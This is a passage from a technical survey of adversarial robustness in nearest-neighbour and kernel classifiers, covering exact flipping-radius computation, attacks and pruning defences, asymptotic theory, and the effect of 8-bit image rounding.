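Researchers called nearest-neighbour classifiers vulnerable several years before anyone calculated an exact flipping radius for them. Ian Goodfellow listed nearest neighbours among vulnerable models in a 2016 lecture. That year, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow attacked nearest neighbours and other classifiers in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. Their MNIST perturbations changed pixels by 0.25 to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 to 77 grey levels. Such large changes can't show whether a change of less than one level would also flip a label. Determining that requires each image's flipping radius, or at least a reliable bound on it.

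### The nearest point of each cell

A 1-NN label changes when the query enters the Voronoi cell of a training example from another class. Wang and colleagues (2019) used this to calculate the exact flipping radius, the smallest distance the query must move to reach such a cell, as did Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019). For each training example of another class, they find the point of its cell closest to the query, then take the smallest of these distances. Each search is a linear programme for L∞ changes and a quadratic programme (minimising a sum of squares under linear conditions) for L2 changes.

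Suppose a two-pixel database has circles at (100, 108) and (106, 100) and a cross at (106, 108), and the query is (100, 100). The squared distances are 64 and 36 to the circles and 100 to the cross, so 1-NN predicts "circle". The query is closer to the cross than to the circle at (100, 108) once its first pixel passes 103, and closer to the cross than to the circle at (106, 100) once its second pixel passes 104. The nearest point of the cross's cell is therefore the corner (103, 104), so the radius is 5 levels in L2 and 4 in L∞.

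A simpler attack moves the query straight towards a training example of another class. Wang and colleagues disproved an earlier claim that the smallest perturbation always lies on such a line. For example, suppose a query is at (100, 100), a circle at (130, 100) and a cross at (130, 102). Raising the second pixel by slightly more than one level flips the label. Moving straight towards the cross raises the first pixel by 15 levels for every level it raises the second, and changing the first pixel doesn't affect which example is nearer. The straight-line attack therefore overestimates the radius by a factor of about 15, and in other examples the factor can be arbitrarily large.

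These methods rely on the classifier using Euclidean distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, point out that cells based on other distances need not be convex, which makes the nearest point harder to find. The programmes of Wang and colleagues also omit the limits on pixel values, so the true radius can be larger than the calculated one.

### Lower bounds and pruning

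For each MNIST image, about 54,000 training examples belong to other classes, and each of these requires its own quadratic programme. A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one programme with 6,000 training examples. At that rate, one image would take more than 12 days. Wang and colleagues avoid nearly all of this work by using lower bounds that are quick to calculate.

To see where the bounds come from, let b be an example of another class and a₁, a₂ and so on the examples of the predicted class. Write Mᵢ for the distance margin between b and aᵢ. A perturbation η lowers this margin by 2η·(b − aᵢ), so to reach b's cell it must satisfy 2η·(b − aᵢ) ≥ Mᵢ for every i. We can multiply each condition by any weight λᵢ that isn't negative and add them up. Since a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, the result is

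‖η‖₂ ≥ Σ λᵢMᵢ / (2‖Σ λᵢ(b − aᵢ)‖₂).

Every choice of weights that makes the denominator nonzero gives a valid lower bound. Putting all the weight on one example gives the two-example formula. In the corner example, this gives 36/12 = 3 levels for one circle and 64/16 = 4 for the other. With equal weights on both circles, the margins add up to 100 and the differences to (6, 8), which has length 10, so the bound is 100/20 = 5 levels, which is the true radius. Finding the best weights is called the dual problem, and its solution matches the radius in general. For L∞ changes, the L1 norm replaces the length in the denominator.

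Any perturbation that flips the label gives an upper bound on the radius, so the algorithm starts with the closest examples of other classes and keeps the smallest label-flipping perturbation found so far. It skips every example whose quickly computed lower bound exceeds the size of that perturbation. On MNIST, this left an average of 2.53 programmes to solve per image, and computing the exact radii of 100 test images took about three minutes.

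Wang and colleagues compared the exact calculation with methods that need less computation on 100 correctly classified test images from MNIST and 100 from Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format. The table gives the average L2 radius each method found, converted to grey levels.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-example formula for every pair | 349 | 274 | Lower bound |
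| Exact calculation | 380 | 288 | Exact radius |
| One programme, for the closest example of another class | 390 | 291 | Upper bound |
| Gradient attack on a smoothed version of 1-NN | 412 | 322 | Upper bound |
| Straight towards a nearby example of another class | 472 | 369 | Upper bound |
| Towards the average of another class | 1,163 | 1,066 | Upper bound |

Proving that an image meets the insensitivity requirement takes a lower bound of at least one level on the L∞ size of the smallest change that flips its label. An attack can only prove that an image fails the requirement, by finding a flip smaller than one level. If the attack finds only larger flips, a smaller one may still exist.

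### Several neighbours

The exact method becomes impractical for k-NN because each possible set of k nearest examples has its own region. With 60,000 training examples and k = 3, there are about 36 trillion sets. Yang and colleagues therefore search only the regions around the 50 closest training examples with a different label. Every change they find does flip the label, but a region they skipped may contain a smaller one.

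Yang and colleagues tested this shortcut on 1-NN, where the exact radius is available. On one pair of MNIST digits and two pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes, the shortcut overestimated the average L∞ radius by at most about 4%, while three other attacks overestimated it by factors of 2.3 to 6.4. They had first compressed each image to 25 numbers, so their radii don't convert to grey levels.

Wang and colleagues also found a lower bound for k-NN that doesn't require solving an optimisation problem. With two classes and k = 3, an attacker who wants the label "cross" needs at least two crosses among the three nearest examples. At most one circle can then be among the three, so both crosses must be closer than every circle but one. For each cross, the method calculates the distance from the query to the boundary between that cross and each circle, and takes the second largest. The second smallest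 of these numbers over all crosses is the lower bound. For larger k, the method uses the (k + 1)/2-th largest and smallest numbers instead, and takes no longer.

The bounds on the average L2 radius move apart as k grows. For MNIST's 8s and 0s, they were 578 and 636 levels for k = 1, 569 and 788 for k = 3, and 557 and 965 for k = 9. These bounds don't show whether the average radius rises or falls with k.

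Sumiya cites a newer method for k-NN from *Robustness Verification of k-Nearest Neighbors by Abstract Interpretation* (Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella, 2024). Abstract interpretation calculates with whole ranges of inputs instead of single inputs, so it can prove that every input in a range gets the same label.

### Gradient attacks on a smoothed rule

Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, but a nearest-neighbour label is constant within each region, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore replace the vote with a smooth function of the distances. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, choose a few nearby training images as guides, half from the correct class and half from another. They use the distance from the query to its kth neighbour as a threshold. Gradient descent then moves the query until the guides from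 the other class are inside the threshold and those from the correct class are outside, with a penalty for large perturbations. The attack updates the guides and the threshold every 20 steps because the neighbours change as the query moves.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKnn*, instead train a small neural network component to imitate the output of k-NN, and use its gradients to attack the classifier. They report that their attack succeeds more often, and with smaller perturbations, than earlier ones. Both methods give only upper bounds on the radius.

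Sitawarin and Wagner tested their attack on MNIST's 3s and 5s, with 1,000 training images of each. For 1-NN, the exact average L2 radius was 631 levels. Their attack found 701, and an older gradient attack found 876. For 5-NN, which had no exact value available, their attack found 788 levels in about five minutes, while the 50-region shortcut found 828 in 44 hours. The shortcut is therefore accurate for 1-NN but not for larger k.

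The attack covers only L2 perturbations. Sitawarin and Wagner explain that gradient methods generally don't work well for finding the smallest L∞ perturbation, the kind that matters for the insensitivity requirement.

### From average radii to single images

An L2 radius still gives a lower bound on the L∞ radius. An L∞ change of r levels on MNIST's 784 pixels has an L2 norm of at most 28r, so an image's L∞ radius is at least 1/28 of its L2 radius. Given the exact L2 averages of 380 and 288 levels, the average L∞ radius is at least 13.6 levels on MNIST and 10.3 on Fashion-MNIST. A typical correctly classified image easily meets the requirement, but some images could still have radii below one level.

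Ordinary accuracy minus robust accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly but can be flipped within the budget. This is an upper limit on the share that a sub-step perturbation can flip. The table gives this difference for the L∞ results of Wang and colleagues and of Hagai and Weiss, who used 45 two-class problems from CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Correct when unaltered | Correct under every change in the budget | L∞ budget in levels | Correct but flippable below one level |
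|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten classes | 96.59% | 72.94% | 25.5 | at most 23.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 76.53% | 21.75% | 25.5 | at most 54.78% |
| CIFAR-10, average of 45 pairs | 75.11% | 58.76% | 8 | at most 16.35% |

The limit of 54.78% for Fashion-MNIST is nearly useless because the budget is more than 25 times the size of a sub-step perturbation. The limit for CIFAR-10 is more informative. At least 58.76% of the test images meet the requirement, which is 78% of those that 1-NN labels correctly. The subtraction gives no information about the 24.89% that 1-NN mislabels. The requirement applies to them too, because a wrong label should also stay the same.

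The true share for CIFAR-10 is probably much smaller than 16.35%. If the radii below 8 levels were spread evenly, about 2% of the test images would be classified correctly but could be flipped by a perturbation smaller than one quantisation step. The 2% figure is a guess from two points on a curve.

None of these studies reports how many images have a radius below 1/255, but the exact method could be used to count them. For each test image, the two-example formula would give a lower bound of at least one level for most training examples of other classes, which would rule them out. Linear programmes could check the rest.

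### Training images and a doubtful result

On the CIFAR-10 training images, 1-NN had a robust accuracy of 100% at 8 levels, eight times the requirement, in all 45 problems. Hagai and Weiss's theorems predict this for well-separated classes. In the training images that Hagai and Weiss illustrate, almost every pixel had to change by more than 8 levels to fool 1-NN.

This result extends to 1-NN with all ten classes. To flip the label of a cat image to "dog", an attacker has to bring it closer to some dog than to every cat, which would also flip it in the two-class problem with only cats and dogs. So if no change of up to 8 levels flips a training image in any two-class problem, none flips it in the ten-class problem.

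The test results are less certain. Hagai and Weiss write that they can calculate 1-NN's robust accuracy exactly, but two of their figures for MNIST pairs conflict. They report 85.42% for L2 changes of up to 8.4 and 79.40% for L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Every change within the L∞ limit is also within the L2 limit, because its L2 norm is at most 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. The L2 figure therefore can't be higher on the same images.

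It also looks too high compared with other work. If 85% of the images had an L2 radius of at least 8.4, the average radius would be at least 7.1. In Sitawarin and Wagner's experiment on 3s and 5s, the exact average was 2.5. That experiment used only one pair of digits and fewer training images, but the difference is large. Hagai and Weiss's calculation probably missed some flips.

Their CIFAR-10 figures don't contradict each other in this way. But if the calculation missed flips there too, the true robust accuracy would be below 58.76%, and more than 16.35% of the test images could be classified correctly but have labels that flip within 8 levels. The limit in the table holds only if these figures are exact.

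### Comparison with neural networks

On unaltered MNIST digits, the small convolutional network that Wang and colleagues tested had an error rate of 1.07%, against 3.41% for 1-NN. Under L∞ changes of up to 25.5 levels, the network's error rate rose to at least 81.68% and that of 1-NN to 27.06%. On Fashion-MNIST, the network was far better on unaltered images, but the error rates under attack were much closer, at 81.85% for the network and 78.25% for 1-NN. The 1-NN figures are exact because attack and verification gave the same number. For the network, verification could not guarantee a correct label for any image.

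Hagai and Weiss also included networks trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method that searches for harmful perturbations and trains the network to keep its output stable under them. The table gives average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. Its L2 budget of 443 levels is the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every feature by 8 levels.

| Classifier | Unaltered | L∞ changes up to 8 levels | L2 changes up to 443 levels |
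|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Network, ordinary training | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 58.5% | 14.1% |
| TRADES, settings tuned for each pair | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| TRADES, trained for both norms | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |

With its recommended settings, TRADES was about as robust as 1-NN against L∞ changes. Tuning the settings for each pair put it almost 15 points ahead. The networks' figures are upper bounds from an attack, so subtracting 73.4% from 92.7% doesn't give a guaranteed limit on how many images a sub-step perturbation could flip.

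1-NN was far ahead against L2 changes. Hagai and Weiss describe L2 changes as "only slightly different" from those used in training, but the L2 budget is much more permissive. It allows every L∞ change of up to 8 levels, and also lets an attacker change three features from 0 to 255. The tuned networks lost 45 points when the budget changed from L∞ to L2, while 1-NN lost only 6.

The two-example formula helps explain why 1-NN loses so little. It uses the L1 distance between the two training examples for the L∞ radius and the Euclidean distance for the L2 radius, and is otherwise the same. If the differences between the examples follow a bell curve around zero, their L1 distance is about 0.8 × √3,072 times their Euclidean distance. An L2 budget of 443 levels then flips the same images as an L∞ budget of 10 levels. Since 1-NN lost about 2 points per level over the first 8 levels, it should lose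 about 4 points over two more, not far from the 6 it lost.

Hagai and Weiss found a similar pattern with 69 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. 1-NN withstood L2 changes better than almost all of the networks, but the networks did better against L∞ changes to test images. Hagai and Weiss don't recommend 1-NN on raw pixels as an image classifier, because its accuracy on unaltered images is too low.

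One can also use Voronoi cells to train a network. Standard adversarial training looks for harmful perturbations up to a fixed size around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead search within the image's Voronoi cell, which is larger where other classes are far away. On MNIST, their network was about as robust as a standard adversarially trained one for changes of up to 76.5 levels, the size used to train the standard network. At 102 levels, their network kept 76.3% accuracy and the standard network 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, the two were equally robust on average across the perturbation sizes tested.

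### How weak attacks distort the comparison

Sitawarin and Wagner also tested 5-NN on the full MNIST collection, along with several classifiers that apply k-NN to a network's internal signals. The older gradient attack flipped 5-NN on only 97% of the images, with an average L2 change of 846 levels. Flipping an ordinary network took 356 levels and flipping an adversarially trained one took 721, so 5-NN appeared to be the most robust of the three. The stronger attack flipped 5-NN on every image with an average change of 558 levels, making 5-NN less robust than the adversarially trained network.

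None of the combined classifiers was more robust than the adversarially trained network by itself. Deep k-NN, which adds up the votes of neighbours at every layer of a network, took a change of 447 levels to flip with an ordinary network and 628 with an adversarially trained one. Two other designs took 387 and 321 levels with an ordinary network.

### Adding and removing training examples

Adversarial training made 1-NN less robust in experiments by Yang and colleagues, although it usually makes networks more robust. They attacked each training image and added the altered copy to the database with its original label. The average radius fell by 12% for MNIST's 1s and 7s, and by 10% and 17% for the two pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes. An added copy lies close to images of the other class, so it can push the boundary towards them.

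Adversarial pruning worked better. It deletes as few training examples as possible so that any two remaining examples of different classes are at least a chosen distance apart. With two classes, finding the fewest deletions is equivalent to a matching problem that computers can solve efficiently, but with three or more classes it is NP-hard. Pruning raised the average radius by 39% for the digits, and by 159% and 19% for the clothing. These averages include only images that each classifier labels correctly, so they don't show how many correct labels the classifier loses through pruning.

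### Kernel machines

Kernel machines are similar to the smoothed rule that gradient attacks use. They score each class by summing a contribution from every training example. Each contribution is a learned weight multiplied by a kernel, a function that shrinks with distance. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance and σ a length scale. If two examples have equal weights and their squared distances differ by a margin M, the closer one contributes exp(M/2σ²) times as much. For the margin of 40 in the original two-pixel example, this factor is 1.2 when σ is 10 levels and 148 when σ is 2. With equal weights and a small enough σ, the nearest example dominates and the classifier behaves like 1-NN.

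Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared several kernel machines with neural networks. On KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, they allowed L∞ changes of up to 40 levels. A Gaussian kernel machine trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, while two adversarially trained networks kept 28.0% and 20.1%. The kernel alone doesn't explain this, because two machines with the same kernel but different loss functions kept only 12.5% and 16.2%. On unaltered images, the most robust machine was less accurate than almost all the other models.

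Shorter length scales made the kernel machines more robust, which is consistent with the good results of 1-NN. The two classifiers still differ at short length scales because the kernel machines have learned weights.

The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Kernel machines beat a simple fully connected network in four of five randomly chosen pairs of classes, by up to 4%. A small convolutional network did about as well as the kernel machines against L2 changes and better against L∞ changes.

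These figures come from attacks, so the true robust accuracies may be lower. Yadav and colleagues checked them with an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores. They found no general problem, but did find that the ordinary attacks had overestimated the robustness of one type of approximate kernel machine.

They also estimated flipping radii for 388 Fashion-MNIST test images that every model labelled correctly, by repeatedly narrowing down the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded. For the median image, the kernel machine trained with the logistic loss had a larger estimated radius than networks adversarially trained at 8 levels. The published curves show ratios between the radii of different models, so we can't tell from them how many images a sub-step perturbation could flip.

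## How the number of neighbours, the sample size and the dimension change the answer

For 1-NN, adding a training example can reduce a query's flipping radius only if the example belongs to a class other than the predicted one. A growing training set gains examples of both the predicted class and other classes, so its effect on robustness depends on how the labels are arranged. Wang and colleagues analysed this in 2018 for two classes and Euclidean distance.

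The paper models labelled examples as random draws from a fixed distribution. Let p(x) be the probability that an example at x is labelled "circle" rather than "cross". The labels are mixed at x if p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The paper measures robustness as the share of inputs whose flipping radius is at least r. Astuteness, also called robust accuracy, is the share of inputs that meet this condition and are correctly classified. A classifier can score badly because of the distribution, too few examples, or its training algorithm.

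### A fixed number of neighbours

Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed k, a query's flipping radius tends to 0 as the database grows. The result assumes that the examples have a probability density, that p varies continuously, and that the labels are mixed at the query.

To prove this, we draw an arbitrarily small ball around the query and pack many smaller balls inside it without overlaps. In a large enough database, each small ball contains at least k examples, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it. The votes at different centres are then independent. Even if crosses are rare, each centre has some fixed chance of getting the label "cross", so with enough balls, some centre almost certainly gets "cross" and another gets "circle". Both centres are inside the original ball, and one of them has a different label from the query.

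The table works this out for a region with 90% circles and 10% crosses.

| k | Chance that a centre gets the label "cross" | Balls needed for a 99% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 44 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 163 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 536 |
| 9 | 0.089% | about 5,170 |
| 25 | 0.000016% | about 28 million |

A larger k delays the failure, but no fixed k prevents it. Ordinary accuracy can stay high even as robust accuracy falls. In this region, the accuracy of 1-NN tends to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, while its robust accuracy at any fixed radius tends to 0.

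### Letting k grow with the database

The Bayes classifier gives each input its more probable label, so it is the most accurate classifier possible. Wang and colleagues prove that, with n examples in d dimensions, k-NN becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust as n grows, if k grows at least in proportion to √(dn log n) and k/n shrinks.

Accuracy alone requires a much smaller k, because the vote only has to be representative around a typical query. An attacker can search for the least representative group of neighbours near the query, so robustness requires the vote to be representative in every ball of k examples at once. Balls can pick out roughly n^(d+1) different groups from n examples, and the logarithm of that number gives the factor d log n.

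Without the theorem's constants, the formula gives k ≈ 22,700 for MNIST's 60,000 training images and k ≈ 40,800 for CIFAR-10's 50,000. At most 5,000 of those 40,800 neighbours could belong to the query's own class. Wang and colleagues call such values of k too high to use.

They leave open whether k has to grow so fast, but one of their lemmas suggests that it does not. Dividing its bound by k/n shows that the error in the share of circles is at most about 8D/k + 4√(D/k) for all balls at once, where D is roughly d log n. This error vanishes whenever k grows faster than d log n. The improvement does not help with images, since d log n is about 33,000 for CIFAR-10.

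### Removing training examples

Wang and colleagues therefore kept 1-NN and changed its database. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Take a vote among each training example's nearest neighbours, and call the result confident if the majority is large enough. With the paper's settings and 2,000 examples, this means more than 95% of 157 neighbours.
2. Protect an example if its own label matches its confident label and all training examples within a distance r have that same confident label.
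3. Delete as few unprotected examples as possible, so that any two remaining examples with different labels are more than r apart.

The paper's theorem covers queries well inside a confident region that have training examples within a small distance τ. Its lower bound on the flipping radius, r − 2τ, appears to be twice as large as it should be. Two remaining examples with different labels may be only just over r apart, which puts the boundary about r/2 from each. The triangle inequality then gives a lower bound of r/2 − τ.

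Wang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary 1-NN and with 1-NN trained on added adversarial examples. The method did best at every attack size on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking half-moons and on predicting the age of abalones from seven measurements. On MNIST's 1s and 7s, it was slightly less accurate than the others under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. Attacks designed on a neural network were weak against all the 1-NN classifiers because they changed many pixels that are dark in both digits, which moves the image away from both classes and hardly affects the distance margin.

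These attacks give only upper bounds on robustness. Yang and colleagues later calculated exact radii on the data from their pruning experiments. The method raised the average L∞ radius by 6% for the 1s and 7s, by 93% and 5% for the two pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes, and by 100% for the half-moons. Adversarial pruning, which protects no examples, raised it more in all four cases.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method approximates. Protecting confident examples leads towards the Bayes classifier, which can be fragile. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) give an example in which p takes values both above and below one half within distance r of every input. The Bayes classifier then has a robust accuracy of 0%, while a classifier that always answers "circle" has 50%. They prove that pruning followed by k-NN approaches the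 highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach, provided k/n tends to 0.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) compared methods for classifying tumours as benign or malignant from three measurements. Averaged over 17 attack sizes, the modified 1-NN (9.6%) and pruned k-NN (8.9%) had higher error rates than two adversarially trained networks (6.8% and 7.0%) and the paper's own method, which fits local polynomials (6.4%).

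### Separated classes give the opposite result

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that if examples of different classes are always more than 2r apart, the robust accuracy of k-NN at every radius below r tends to 100% as the database size n grows, provided k/n tends to 0. This holds even for k = 1.

Hagai and Weiss's limit theorem for 1-NN is a similar result. The same reasoning works for larger k because a large database contains k examples of the query's class very close to the query.

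This doesn't contradict the theorem about fixed k, which requires mixed labels. When the classes are separated, p(x) is 0 or 1 wherever examples occur, and no example of one class appears among those of the other, however many one collects. Wang and colleagues prove a similar positive result for regions where the label is certain.

Label errors can change which of the two theorems applies. If annotators mislabel a random 1% of examples, p changes from 1 to 0.99. With a fixed k, the limiting radius then drops to 0, even though the pictures are as well separated as before.

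Some methods aren't robust even when the classes are separated. A histogram classifier divides the space into cells and takes a vote in each, with a default label for empty cells. On half-moons without noise, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri found that the robust accuracy of 1-NN approached 100% as they added examples, while the histogram's approached 50%. An adversary could push an input into an empty cell, where it got the default label even if its nearest examples all had the other label.

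### What a grid of 256 levels changes

The theorem about mixed labels assumes a probability density, which 8-bit images don't have. Its proof needs differently labelled examples at different points arbitrarily close to the query, but a ball of radius less than one level around an 8-bit query contains no other 8-bit image. The derivation below shows what happens for 8-bit images.

If the number of features and levels stays fixed while the database grows without limit, every storable image that can occur eventually appears in it many times, with conflicting labels if that image can have more than one label. A storable query then has copies in the database, and by the half-step guarantee they remain nearest when every feature moves by less than half a level. So if the program breaks ties by a fixed rule, the flipping radius is at least half a level and does not tend to 0. This holds for any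 fixed k once the database contains k copies of the query.

The rule for ties determines whether 1-NN is also robust to changes between half a level and a full level. If every storable image can occur, finding the nearest example amounts to rounding the input and looking up a label.

- If the program uses the label of the first copy, each image's label is an independent draw. Away from the ends of the scale, an image has 3^d − 1 neighbours that differ from it by at most one level per feature. With only ten features, that is 59,048 neighbours. Even if just 1% of labels are crosses, at least one neighbour is almost certainly a cross. The radius at a circle is then exactly half a level, and the classifier violates the insensitivity requirement.
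- If the program takes a vote among all copies, each image gets its more probable label. The requirement then fails only at images next to the Bayes classifier's own boundary.

No real dataset comes close to this limit. MNIST's format allows 256^784, or about 10^1,888, different images, and CIFAR-10's allows about 10^7,398. Even repeated photographs of one scene would practically never match. If noise sets each of a photograph's 3,072 values to one of two levels with equal probability, it takes on the order of 10^462 photographs before any two are likely to be identical. Exact duplicates in real datasets are more likely to come from copied files.

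A new query therefore normally has no copy in the database, so the half-step guarantee does not cover it. The grid still guarantees a minimum radius, but a much smaller one. Squared distances between storable images are whole numbers, so the distance margin is at least 1 unless there is a tie. The L1 distance between two training images is at most 255d, so by the two-example formula the radius is at least 1/(510d). For CIFAR-10's format this is about 1/1,600,000 of a level, which keeps the radius above 0 but is too small to be useful as protection.

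### Intrinsic dimension

As examples are added, a query's nearest neighbours get closer at a rate that depends on the local intrinsic dimension, ℓ. If F(s) is the probability that an example lies within a distance s of the query, then ℓ is the limit of s·F′(s)/F(s) as s shrinks to 0. For small s, the number of examples within s of the query grows roughly as s^ℓ. On a plane, doubling the distance gives four times as many examples, so ℓ = 2. Photographs have thousands of features but vary in far fewer independent ways, so their ℓ can be much smaller than d. Copying every pixel into a block multiplies all distances by the same factor but leaves ℓ and the flipping radius unchanged.

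Halving the distance to the nearest example takes about 2^ℓ times as many examples, which is about a million times as many if ℓ is 20. The average L∞ radius on MNIST is at least 13.6 levels. If ℓ were 20 and the radius shrank in proportion to the spacing between examples, reducing that average to one level would take at least 10^22 times as many training images.

A high ℓ slows this shrinkage, but it also makes the neighbours easier to reorder. If the count grows as s^ℓ, the nearest example is about k^(−1/ℓ) times as far away as the kth. For k = 100, that is 10% of the distance when ℓ is 2 and 91% when ℓ is 50. In the second case, the attacker needs only a small move, relative to these distances, to make the 100th neighbour the nearest.

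Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved a version of this. In a large enough database, one can expect the kth neighbour to become the nearest if the query moves towards it by slightly more than a fraction

1 − (2k)^(−2/ℓ)

of the distance, as long as this is below one half. Some of the same researchers later published the smaller value 1 − k^(−1/ℓ), and stated that any larger move was certain to succeed.

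In *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, Furon (2022) showed that this is not certain by deriving the exact distribution of the required fraction in the limit of a large database. The fraction is 1 − B^(1/ℓ), where B follows the Beta(1, k − 1) distribution. For k = 100, a move of exactly 1 − k^(−1/ℓ) succeeds with probability 0.99^99, or 37%, whatever ℓ is. Furon's main result is for moving the stored example towards the query, but he argues that it also applies to moving the query. The table gives the fractions for the 100th neighbour.

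| ℓ | Bound from 2016 | 1 − k^(−1/ℓ) | Furon's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 21% | 22% |
| 50 | 19% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Amsaleg and colleagues tested their bound on a billion image descriptors, each a list of 128 numbers that summarises a patch of a picture. Of 10,000 queries, only 22 needed a move larger than the bound. For neural-network features of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures, the required move also fell as ℓ rose, but it exceeded the bound for many queries. Amsaleg and colleagues explain that these databases are too small for the theorem, which needs more examples as ℓ rises.

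Furon's distribution fitted six large datasets closely. It did so even though two of them contain only whole numbers from 0 to 255, which violates his assumption that distances vary continuously, so a grid this fine makes little difference to the result. The fit was worse for three datasets when the target was to become the single nearest neighbour. Furon suspects that near-duplicates of the query were already much closer than the rest, which would make them harder to displace.

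These fractions are still large compared with a sub-step perturbation. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image's 100th neighbour has a different label and is 2,000 levels away in L2. A sub-step perturbation has an L2 norm below 55.4 levels, or 2.8% of that distance. By Furon's median, ℓ would have to be about 177 for a perturbation of that size to succeed half the time, but Amsaleg and colleagues plot values only up to 90 for features of photographs. An attack that doesn't aim straight at one neighbour could need a smaller perturbation.

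### Random changes

Rounding error is much less harmful than the worst perturbation of the same size per feature because random changes mostly cancel, as they do with linear classifiers. With two training examples, independent and uniform rounding errors change the distance margin with a standard deviation of about 0.58 times the Euclidean distance between the examples. The worst perturbation of half a level per feature changes the margin by the L1 distance between the examples.

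For the dark and light images with every value at 100 or 121, the change in margin caused by rounding has a standard deviation of 672 and a maximum of 64,512, a ratio of 96. Suppose the unrounded image of a scene has a flipping radius of 0.02 of a level, which corresponds to a margin of about 2,580, or 3.8 standard deviations. Rounding would flip its label less than once in 10,000 cases, but an attacker could flip it by moving every feature by slightly more than 0.02 of a level.

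Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, studied the effect on error rates. They moved each test input a distance ω in a random direction and calculated how much more often k-NN errs than the Bayes classifier does on unaltered inputs. For smooth distributions, the extra error is a sum of three terms:

- a term of order (k/n)^(4/d), because distant neighbours have different label probabilities
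- a term of order 1/k, because a vote among few neighbours is noisy
- a term proportional to ω²/d, because the input has moved.

With the best k, the movement has a negligible effect as long as ω is much smaller than n^(−2/(d+4)).

The third term contains ω²/d because only movement across the decision boundary matters, and a perturbation in a random direction produces little of that movement. Rounding errors on a CIFAR-10 image have a typical L2 length of √(3,072/12) = 16 levels, but their variance in any one direction is only 1/12 of a squared level. If the attacker chooses the direction, ω²/d becomes 2ω², which is 2d times as large, or 6,144 times for CIFAR-10, although Xing and colleagues describe this as a change in the constant only.

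Adding the same noise to the training examples as well provably gives no improvement in the limit when ω is small. It did help in a simulation with 64 examples and very large noise, where the extra error fell from about 14% to 12%.

### Attackers who know the true label

The attacker in this analysis knows p but not the input's true label, which matters near the boundary. Suppose a single grey value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 255, and the probability of the label "light" rises linearly from 0 to 1 over that range. The Bayes classifier switches labels at 127.5. The table gives the increase in its error rate when the attacker can move the value by 1 or 10 levels.

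| Change | 1 level | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down at random | 0.0015% | 0.15% |
| Across the boundary whenever possible | 0.0031% | 0.31% |
| Chosen with knowledge of the true label | 0.39% | 4.1% |

Near the boundary, both labels are almost equally likely, so switching predictions without knowing the true label corrects nearly as many errors as it causes. An attacker who knows the label switches only correct predictions, so the damage grows in proportion to the size of the change rather than to its square.

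Zhang and colleagues prove, for classifiers in general, that the extra error under this stronger attacker is within a factor of two of the ordinary extra error plus the share of inputs that have both labels within the attack radius r. More training data reduces the ordinary extra error, but in the worst case some extra error under attack remains even if the distribution is fully known.

Their best classifier averages over regions wider than the attack radius r. If p changes at most in proportion to distance, the width is of order √r once the database is large, or about 0.1 for an attack of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a fixed k, the region containing the k neighbours keeps shrinking as the database grows, until many such regions, each with its own vote, fit inside the attack radius. Wang and colleagues use this in their proof to show that both labels occur near the query.

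Averaging over more neighbours can reduce ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, over a range of attack sizes, a classifier whose ordinary error shrinks at the best possible rate cannot also achieve the best rate under attack. In their one-dimensional example, that classifier's extra error under attack shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−3/8). The ratio between the two grows slowly, reaching about 1.8 at a million examples if the constants are equal.

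## What rounding does to attacks, and coarser rounding as a defence

A flipping radius allows changes of any fraction of a level, but an attacker who delivers an ordinary image file can't make them. Programs that open PNG and JPEG files normally get 8-bit whole numbers, so each value either stays the same or changes by at least one level. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) points out that rounding a fractional perturbation to save it can restore the correct label. A few formats, such as TIFF and OpenEXR, can store fractions, but *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that image classification rarely uses them.

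Most research on this problem concerns neural networks. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) reviewed 25 papers from two computer vision conferences and found that 88% of them proposed attacks whose output was not a storable image. Its example is a network that tags pictures on a social media site. An attacker may have a copy of the network at home and feed it any numbers, but has to upload a file to fool the site. The site scales or shrinks the picture only after the upload, so the attacker can't add fractional values at that stage either.

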